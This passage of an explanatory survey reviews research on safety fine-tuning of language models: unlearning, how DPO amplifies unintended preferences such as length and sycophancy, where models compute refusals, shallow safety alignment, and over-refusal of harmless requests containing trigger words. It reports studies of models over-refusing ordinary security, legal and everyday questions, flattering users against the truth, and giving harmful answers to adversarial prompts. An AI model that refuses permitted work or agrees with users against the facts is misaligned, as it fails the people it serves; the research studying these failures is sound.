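The model's general knowledge hardly changed, while facts such as the year of the shuttle's first flight mostly disappeared. Peleg and colleagues designed JensUn++, which trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten facts and otherwise match the original model. The resulting model no longer had trouble with the word "Challenger", but it still lost every other fact about the shuttle.

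They then added harmless questions to the retain set, some about the shuttle and others using the word "Challenger" in different contexts. JensUn++ now answered 36% of the shuttle questions correctly, close to the original 44%. This fits the calculation above, in which the second term of the loss protects only words that appear in the retain text. Leaving out the questions that used "Challenger" in other contexts made little difference, probably because the shuttle questions contained the word too. In a harder test, three models unlearned four topics in turn, and JensUn++ still lost 2.7 to 9.4 points on the questions closest to the forgotten facts. These topics were historical events and public figures, so the results may not carry over fully to hazardous biology, where the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is less clear.

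*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), the paper on the original JensUn, reports a lower rate of failure. The model refused or gave broken answers in 4.2% of its responses to harmless questions close to the forgotten topics. The rate ranged from 0.5% for space missions to 9.0% for the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. But these questions came from the retain set used in training, so the rate on new questions could well be higher. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to fix RMU more directly, by disturbing selected internal features instead of all of them equally. To be selective enough, the method must leave the model able to answer harmless questions that contain the forgotten words.

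Developers can also filter hazardous documents out of the data before training, the approach that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies. This should avoid the single-word failure, because no stage of training teaches the model to disrupt its own activity when a word appears. The retrained TOFU model offers limited support for this, since it was never trained on the forgotten authors and had no trouble with the paired question. But if the filter removes every document that mentions a virus, the model will also miss the harmless facts in those documents and may give a poor answer to a doctor who asks about the virus.

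## Supervised and preference fine-tuning compared

A language model trained only on general text continues whatever text it receives. Developers then fine-tune it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests, using either examples of good answers or comparisons between better and worse ones. Training on comparisons rewards any property that regularly separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, whether or not the raters intended it. The choice of method also seems to change how a model computes a refusal, although the evidence comes from only three fairly small models.

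### Learning from answers and from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. For a question x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

SFT loss = − sum over t of log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives each token after the question and the earlier tokens. The loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same frequencies as the examples. If 70% of the example answers use bullet points, the ideal model uses bullet points 70% of the time.

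Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, usually follows SFT. It needs a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l to each question, and a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. Its loss is

DPO loss = − log σ( β × [ log(π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) ] )

Here π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models give the whole answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference. The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. DPO treats β × log(π / π_ref) as an answer's reward, so the loss is low when these rewards predict the raters' choices.

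Suppose someone asks whether a mallard is a land bird. The preferred answer correctly says no and explains why in three sentences, while the rejected answer wrongly says yes in one. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Answer | Reference model | After some training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −60 | −55 | +5 |
| Rejected | −50 | −57 | −7 |

Before training, both changes are zero, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After training, with β = 0.1, the number inside σ is 0.1 × (5 + 7) = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. The pair's weight in the next update is one minus this probability, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.23. Only the difference between the changes matters, so the loss would be the same if the preferred answer's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 17.

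### Why unintended properties earn a reward

The preferred answer about the mallard is correct, but it is also longer, and the loss does not specify that it was preferred for being correct. A weight change that made all long answers more likely would also lower the loss on this pair. Over many pairs, training reinforces a property that is more common in the preferred answers, while the effects of a property that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers tend to cancel out.

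DPO can also amplify a mild preference. Suppose raters see pairs of answers that differ only in their use of bullet points, and choose the one with bullet points 70% of the time. The difference in reward is then log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the ideal DPO solution multiplies the reference model's odds of using bullet points by e^(0.85/β). With β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 4,800, so a model that used bullet points half the time would end up using them more than 99.9% of the time. SFT on the chosen answers would train the model to use them 70% of the time. Real DPO training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

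In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this by ending every answer in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a woman or a man, and a white or a black person. Sixty simulated raters voted partly on quality and partly on the name, with an average bias towards women's names and names associated with black people. Before DPO, the models used each kind of name about half the time. After DPO, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters gave women's names a probability of 96% and names associated with black people 99%, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B were almost the same. The racial shift occurred even though a third of the raters favoured names associated with white people.

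Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone can't show whether a property deserves its reward. If the property's true value rises and every rater's bias towards it falls by the same amount, the probability of every vote stays the same. Someone therefore has to decide which properties should not count. The researchers declared the names irrelevant and added a bias term for them to the loss, which removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But when they declared only one of the two properties irrelevant, the other stayed in the model.

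### Longer answers

Ferrara and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with real raters. They used MultiPref, a public dataset of judgements by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, raters chose it about 73% of the time. DPO lengthened the small Qwen model's answers from 289 tokens to 385, and those of Llama-3.1-8B from 310 to 378. Both models had already been through SFT on the preferred answers, so DPO added this length beyond any they had learned by imitation.

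Some of the extra length may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better. But the DPO models' implicit rewards predicted the raters' choices 9 to 13 percentage points more accurately when the answers differed greatly in length than when they did not. This suggests that the models had learned to reward length itself.

A model can learn a preference without showing it clearly in its answers. The same raters favoured formatted text about as strongly as long text, yet DPO changed how often the models used formatting by less than the margin of error. The implicit rewards still predicted choices about 7 points better when only one answer had formatting. Correcting one preference can also strengthen another. When Ferrara and colleagues applied an existing length penalty at its published strength, the small Qwen model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but its rate of formatting rose to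 70%, from 62% after ordinary DPO.

Preferred and rejected answers can differ in length even when no person has compared them. Developers sometimes take the preferred answers from a stronger model and the rejected ones from a weaker model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in such data, a larger Qwen model gave longer answers than a smaller one in 82% of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. In one dataset for Olmo 2, an open model, the figure was 55%. Balancing the lengths may not be enough, since different models' answers also differed in features such as bold type.

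Current reward models don't all favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using either a short or a long version of the correct solution. One based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct answer 84% of the time when it was long and 50% when it was short. The other four did better when the correct answer was short. One of these, a Llama-based model from AllenAI, scored 81% with short correct answers and 56% with long ones. Its developers may have overcorrected for a preference for length, or the rewriting may have made the long solutions worse. Either way, testing only for a preference for long answers would miss the lower accuracy when the correct answer is long.

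### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The unintended feature in this case is the user's stated belief, and researchers can measure a model's reliance on it by changing the belief while keeping the question the same. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also describes earlier research in which human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

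Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such a preference can grow during training. Suppose a model agrees with a particular false belief with probability p. Under the ideal solution to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the change in this probability is

p × (1 − p) × (E₁ − E₀) ÷ E

where E₁ and E₀ are the averages of e^(reward/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers, and E is the average over all its answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when E₁ is larger than E₀. The change is small if p is close to 0, so a model that is already confident the belief is false is much less likely to start endorsing it.

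Weak optimisation makes a model agree more if agreeing answers get a higher reward on average. Raters can choose agreeing answers more often without this being true, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in each of nine pairs, but only 1% of the time in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so their average is slightly negative. A reward model that fits these votes exactly would therefore give correcting answers the higher average reward.

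Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They wrote prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or questioned a right one, then generated 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement got the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and decreased on the others.

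This result is not very surprising, since selecting for reward should favour whatever the reward favours, but it is still informative because they had measured the rewards on answers from a different model. They also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart. Preference training doesn't have to increase sycophancy, however. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, stresses that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the bias in the comparison data.

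### Planted cues in three kinds of task

If comparisons reward unintended properties, SFT might be safer when the training data contain a spurious cue. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers labelled good or bad and does not need pairs. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematics problems, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a maximum sentence length.

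The researchers planted two types of cue in the preferred answers, which either contained something unnecessary, such as a date, or came from a very narrow range, such as the numbers 1 to 5. The cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and the researchers then tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives average accuracy over the three model sizes, in per cent, first for the 10% condition and then for the 90% condition.

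| Task and cue in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: are between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: contain a particular word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
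| Documents: come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions: use only three words | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

DPO and KTO were much more accurate than SFT on mathematics, but SFT was more accurate on documents in every setting except the one where 90% of the preferred answers were "no answer". In two more instruction tasks, where the preferred answers ended every sentence with a special word, SFT and KTO scored below 1% and DPO scored between 4% and 13%, so these results are weak evidence about the cues.

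Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task, and that preference methods may be more vulnerable to superficial cues in questions about documents. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The gaps between the methods were already large with the weak cue, so they probably reflect how each method affects accuracy in general more than how vulnerable it is to the cue. The change from the weak cue to the strong one is better evidence of vulnerability. By that measure, SFT did worst on documents, losing 36 points in one setting and 12 in another, while DPO never lost more than 3 points on any task.

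But DPO may have been more stable just because it changed the models less. SFT used three passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO used one pass and a learning rate of 0.000003. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, and the results don't include their original accuracy or their accuracy after training on clean data. DPO's high mathematics scores could therefore mostly reflect abilities the models already had.

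The amount of training matters in other comparisons too. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with six methods and measured how often adversarial prompts produced harmful answers. The methods gave similar results with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training but diverged with several hundred thousand. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics problems, harmful answers increased fastest under SFT and DPO and were least common under ORPO, which combines the SFT loss with a penalty on rejected answers. On the other three datasets, the differences between these three methods were small when averaged over all amounts of training. The rejected examples for DPO and ORPO also included unsafe answers, which SFT did not use, so the methods differed in data as well as loss.

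Accuracy measures reliance on a cue only indirectly. A model that adds a date to every answer can still be right, so the nearly constant scores for the date cue don't show that the models ignored it. Counting the unnecessary dates in their answers would have tested this directly.

### Where a model computes a refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) looked inside models to find out whether the training method changes how they refuse. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with SFT, ORPO, and reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example answers first explain whether the request is safe. All three methods used harmless instructions together with prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

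To find where in each model refusal could be detected, the researchers subtracted each layer's average activity on 256 harmless prompts from its average on 256 harmful ones. They called this difference the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more like each other than like the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. In Llama and Qwen, the size of the refusal direction peaked in the middle layers after SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning-augmented SFT.

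A readable direction may have no effect on the answer, so Nguyen and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced the activity in one layer with that from a harmless prompt, and measured how much more strongly the model favoured opening its answer with a refusal word than with a compliant one. The effect of the replacement is

(score after replacement − score on harmful prompt) ÷ (score on harmless prompt − score on harmful prompt)

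Suppose the score is 4 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, and replacing a layer's activity lowers the first score to 0. The effect is −4 ÷ −8 = 0.5, which means the replacement removes half of the difference. A negative effect means the original activity was lowering the refusal score.

The late layers had the largest effects under every method. Within those layers, the researchers separately tested attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and MLPs, which process each token's activity on its own.

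| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mainly one attention head, working against refusal (−0.33) | Mainly one MLP, supporting refusal (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread fairly evenly over all components | Uneven, with MLPs working for and against refusal | Spread fairly evenly over all components |
| Qwen3-8B | Mainly MLPs supporting refusal | An MLP working strongly against refusal (−0.36) | Mainly MLPs supporting refusal |

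A single behavioural test did not always show these differences. On one set of adversarial prompts, Llama gave harmful answers 48% of the time after SFT and 45% after reasoning-augmented SFT, a difference within the margin of error. On another set, the figures were 34% and 7%. ORPO had the lowest rates of harmful answers for Llama and Gemma on both sets, but it also made all three models refuse many harmless requests.

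The study's main weakness is that it seems to include only one training run per combination of model and method. The researchers checked whether their results depended on the choice of prompts, but not whether a second run with another random seed would have produced the same components. The data also differed somewhat between methods, because ORPO needs rejected answers and used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The finding that reasoning-augmented SFT differs from the other methods is more convincing than the details for any one component, because it holds in all three models.

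Even that finding may partly reflect the format of the answers. After reasoning-augmented SFT, Gemma and Qwen write an explanation before they refuse, so at the end of the prompt they are about to start reasoning, whereas the other versions are about to refuse or comply. That difference would be enough to give them a different refusal direction. Answer format is less likely to explain the result for Llama, which often refused direct harmful requests without writing out any reasoning.

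Nguyen and colleagues also tried steering, adding a multiple of the refusal direction to a model's activations. In Gemma, this made harmful answers less common and hardly affected accuracy on general knowledge. In the SFT version of Llama, stronger steering reduced accuracy on general knowledge from 35.5% to zero. Refusal and general knowledge may therefore share more features in Llama than in Gemma, although a large enough disturbance can make any model incoherent.

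### Beyond the first few words

In 2024, the best-known explanation of why safety training was fragile was that it mainly changed how answers began. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the original Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had evidently learned from general text that a refusal is seldom followed by the information refused, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making these opening words more likely.

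Qi and colleagues gave the safety-trained and original models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. So when an answer began by complying, the safety-trained models often continued it. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, because people seldom write examples that begin to comply and then refuse. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens get a stronger training signal than later ones.

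Later research suggests that the models still represented harmfulness throughout a harmful answer, even where they did not use this information to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a harmful answer partway through by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of a model's turn. It reports that the activity at those tokens clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, and that this signal grew stronger as the answer went on.

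Newer training methods change more than the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages and measures how much less likely this makes each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction in log-probability was 3.3 with the baseline method (a factor of about 27) and 9.0 with staged training (a factor of about 8,100), so even the baseline had some effect well past the opening. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports large differences from the original model throughout answers to safety questions, but only small ones on general questions.

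A change in later tokens could still be a change in style rather than safety, so an intervention is better evidence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and write down a decision before it replies. The model's predictions change most around that decision, not at the first word. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match, so the reply depended on it.

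Whether the effects of safety training are concentrated in the first few words therefore depends on the training method and data. Nguyen and colleagues' patching results don't show which of their three methods avoids this concentration, because their score measures only the choice between a refusal word and a compliant one. Two models could use different components to make that choice and still behave the same way once a harmful answer has begun.

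## Refusal training and harmless trigger words

Developers teach a language model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain a lot of harmless wording, and the model can learn to refuse harmless requests that share it. This is called over-refusal. Several remedies reduce it considerably, but most also make the model somewhat less safe, and one made a model rely more on a different shortcut.

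### How harmless words come to predict refusal

A typical training set mixes a few harmful requests with many ordinary ones. For example, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Developers can also weight the two parts:

loss = α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers)

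With α = 1, the model trains on refusals alone.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, including harmless parts such as making a video, endorsing a product and the words "Can you help me". The invented counts below show how this can affect one phrase.

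| | Contains "Can you help me" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | 300 | 700 |
| Harmless request, answered | 200 | 19,800 |
| Share refused | 60% | 3.4% |

Like the water background in Waterbirds, the phrase is a spurious feature, and it is easier to detect than an intention. More ordinary data would help only slowly. Adding 20,000 harmless requests, with the phrase in 1% of them as before, would lower the 60% to 43%, while adding 300 harmless requests that all contained the phrase would lower it to 38%.

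### Extracting refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues call the harmless wording left over from a harmful training request a refusal trigger. To extract these triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request to keep them without the harm. They then checked that GPT-4o would answer the new version. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from a filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o also wrote three increasingly loose versions of each trigger, and the loosest could drop any of the original details.

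The researchers tested these on a Llama 3 model modified to refuse very little. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers and 2.0% of the loosest versions. After supervised fine-tuning with α = 0.2, those rates rose to 71.4% and 45.4%. The model refused less often as the wording moved away from the training requests, but 45% is still high for harmless questions. With α = 1, it refused at least 96% of every version, so it had probably begun to refuse nearly everything.

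Xue and colleagues also examined the internal activity of a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals. They measured how similar its activity on ordinary chat requests was to its activity on the triggers, averaging over the later half of the layers. The requests it refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs. This evidence is weaker because the triggers resemble the harmful requests they came from, so closeness to those harmful requests might predict refusal just as well.

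### Why refusals spread to similar requests

Lu and colleagues explain the spread of refusals by the similarity of gradients. In a simplified version with a single refusal score s, one small training step on request x changes the score of another request x′ by about

η × g × [∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)]

Here η is the learning rate, g is how strongly the training example pushes the score up, and ∇s(x) lists how much each weight affects the score for x. The dot product is large when the same weights affect the scores for both requests in the same way. It plays the same role as the overlap between pictures that causes collateral damage in unlearning.

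Suppose the gradient is (2, 1) for a harmful request and (2, −1) for a harmless look-alike. Each has a dot product of 5 with itself and 3 with the other. If η × g is 0.1, a step that teaches the model to refuse the harmful request raises that request's score by 0.5 and the look-alike's by 0.3. A second step of the same size, which teaches the model to answer the look-alike, lowers the look-alike's score by 0.5 and the harmful request's by 0.3. After both steps, the harmful request's score is up by 0.2 and the look-alike's is down by 0.2. The model now separates the two requests better, but the second step has undone more than half of the first step's gain in safety.

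Lu and colleagues measured the similarity in real models using 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. They considered only the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the model refuses. The similarity between harmful requests and look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during safety training. Refusal rates for both kinds of request also rose together in all three models tested. For part of the training, a small Qwen model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

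This explains how refusals spread but not which features make the gradients similar. The cause could be a shared word, topic or way of asking.

### The opening refusal statement

Both the requests and the answers in the training data matter. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest-Safe and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

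| Safety answers in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest-Safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Rationale, then statement | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Rationale only, naming the requested action | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 15 different statements, then rationale | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
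| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on refusal statements and rationales refused, while the model trained on rationales alone gave instructions. The last row is the most informative because thanking the user, which has nothing to do with refusing, did almost as much harm as the refusal statement. So the main problem seems to be that every safety answer opens with the same words. A model can learn to produce a fixed opening whenever it detects a risky word, but to write a rationale about counterfeiting, it has to represent what the user wants to do.

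Another experiment tied the refusal statement to particular words. Kim and Kim chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot", and trained one model for each. In each model's training data, only the safety answers to requests containing its word began with a refusal statement, about 51 out of 256. Each model answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the rationale-only model did. For "shoot", the rate fell from 88% to 72% in the model trained on that word and stayed at 88% to 90% in the other four. The result for "money" is less clear, because the rate fell from 60% to 36% in the model trained on that word but also fell to 42% in the other four. There were only 50 questions per word, so some of these differences amount to a few answers.

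Removing the statement made the models only slightly less safe in these tests. On MaliciousInstruct, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral-7B. On four tests with adversarial prompts, the rationale-only models did about as well as those trained on both the statement and the rationale. The method requires only edited answers, not extra data. But the best version still refused 20% to 28% of the harmless look-alikes, so changing the answers does not fully remove the association between risky words and refusal.

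### One question word in a vision-language model

A word unrelated to danger can also become a trigger. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Developers had fine-tuned it on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs harmful questions with refusals and harmless ones with answers. Chen and colleagues counted the first word of each question and found that only harmful questions began with "Share".

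They then rewrote harmless questions to begin with "Share". The fine-tuned model's refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%, while the original model's stayed at 0.4%. This comes close to the definition of feature reliance, since the question's opening changes while its meaning stays roughly the same. Masking "Share" also lowered the probability of refusal, which supports the explanation that the model relies on that word. An ordinary test of harmless questions would have missed the problem, because few such questions begin with "Share". The same shortcut let some harmful requests through, though less often after the remedy Chen and colleagues propose.

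That remedy is to replace refusal training with unlearning, using RMU and NPO, two methods that researchers also use to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. Neither method needs refusals as training targets, so neither directly teaches the model to associate "Share" with refusal. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless questions refused | Same, beginning with "Share" | Accuracy on ordinary picture questions |
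|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.2 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 77.3 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 77.0 |

Unlearning avoided most of the over-refusal, but it led to slightly more harmful answers and about one point less accuracy than supervised fine-tuning. The word "Share" still made refusals several times as common, so unlearning had not fully removed the shortcut.

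These figures may also leave out a failure. After RMU, the model refused only 5% of harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. "Share" might also cause irrelevant answers to harmless questions, and the refusal rate would not show this. RMU can make language models fail on harmless questions that contain a word from the removed subject, and "Share" occurred only in the harmful questions. Chen and colleagues show an example in which the RMU model answers a harmless "Share" question properly, but the refusal rate can't establish how often that happens. Measuring the accuracy of answers to such questions would show whether unlearning removed the shortcut or changed its effect from refusals to irrelevant answers.

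### Security teams and lawyers

Over-refusal matters most to people whose work involves dangerous subjects. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. These figures include vague answers as well as explicit refusals.

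The requests with security words may have differed in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the words caused the refusals. A classifier that used only the presence of security words and claims of authorization predicted refusals little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.57. One that used embeddings, which represent the meaning of the whole request as numbers, reached 0.83. The models were therefore probably responding to a broader resemblance to harmful requests rather than to a list of forbidden words, which is consistent with the gradient explanation.

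Claiming permission made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which the user claimed authorization, for instance by claiming to be on the defending team. When Campbell and colleagues removed those claims, the rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found a similar effect by adding a legal role to otherwise identical prompts. They asked four small open models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. When the prompt said the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, Llama 3.1's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% on the English versions, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% on the German versions. Apertus, a Swiss model, was affected mainly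 in French, where its rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the role.

On a separate set of harmless questions about violence, crime and similar subjects, every model except Qwen 3 refused significantly more often when the prompt stated a legal role. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this is good evidence that the role caused the increase. It does not show where the models learned to associate the role with refusal. The large differences between models and languages suggest that the training data matter, but Kucherenko and colleagues did not trace the effect to particular training examples.

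### Matching the harmless examples to the harmful ones

If refusals spread because harmless wording occurs mostly in harmful requests, adding harmless requests with the same wording should help. Xue and colleagues tested this with 248 harmless examples based on their triggers and compared them with about 22,000 generic examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the modified Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning.

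| | Before safety training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Difficult harmless look-alikes refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal much more than the generic ones, but it mostly stayed well above its level before safety training. They also made the model somewhat less safe. With reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the model did not refuse 25.3% of harmful requests with matched examples, compared with 8.2% with generic ones. The dot-product calculation predicts some loss of safety, because teaching a model to answer a look-alike also makes it a little more willing to answer the harmful request.

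The generic comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The training run presumably went unusually badly, since the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary examples. Lu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on a similar mixture, and it still answered 59% of the look-alikes from OR-Bench, the benchmark that also supplied the difficult ones in the table. A better comparison uses looser versions of the triggers as the harmless examples. With the loosest versions, the model refused 60.3% of ordinary chat requests, compared with 21.1% for close matches. However, it failed to refuse only 4.2% of harmful requests, compared with 8.0% for close matches. Harmless examples that are closer to the harmful requests therefore seem to reduce refusals of ordinary requests, but also to make the model miss more harmful ones.

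### Separating the requests before safety training

Lu and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by training the model to represent harmful requests and look-alikes differently before it learns to refuse. Using 500 harmful requests and 250 look-alikes, they trained the model to produce different activity for the two groups in a middle layer, while keeping the later layers fixed. They then applied ordinary safety training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, making this activity less similar lowers an upper bound on how similar the gradients can be. The measured gradient similarity also fell.

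On OR-Bench, the share of look-alikes that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 59% to 85%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%. When the same 250 look-alikes were instead added to the ordinary safety training data, Llama answered 59% and Qwen answered 53%. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell only slightly, from 93% to 91% for Llama and from 95% to 94% for Qwen. Other abilities declined more. Llama's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time.

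This looks like a better trade-off than adding matched examples, but the model may have learned a shortcut here too. The harmful requests and the look-alikes came from different collections, so the model could have separated them partly by style. The improvement on look-alikes from other collections suggests that it did not rely on style alone. A stricter test would use pairs of requests with the same source, length and wording that differ only in intent.

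### When a remedy strengthens another shortcut

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, provide the clearest evidence that fixing one shortcut can strengthen another. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. During reinforcement learning for safety, the models seemed to rely first on formatting (the standard markers around a user's message) and then on sensitive words. Refusals of harmless requests kept rising even after the safety reward was near its maximum, so the reward did not reflect the problem.

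Their remedy has two parts. For sensitive words, they masked each word in a harmful request to see how much the refusal depended on it, then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing the most influential words. For formatting, they trained the model to give the same safe answers when it could not use the formatting markers. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. The formatting gap is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often the model responds safely to harmful requests with the usual formatting and without it.

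| Training | Harmless look-alikes refused | Safe responses to harmful requests | Formatting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 46.4% | 1.2 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 99.9% | 6.5 |
| With harmless counter-examples | 28.7% | 98.4% | 12.9 |
| With formatting consistency | 70.0% | 99.3% | 2.6 |
| With both | 31.0% | 97.1% | 3.6 |

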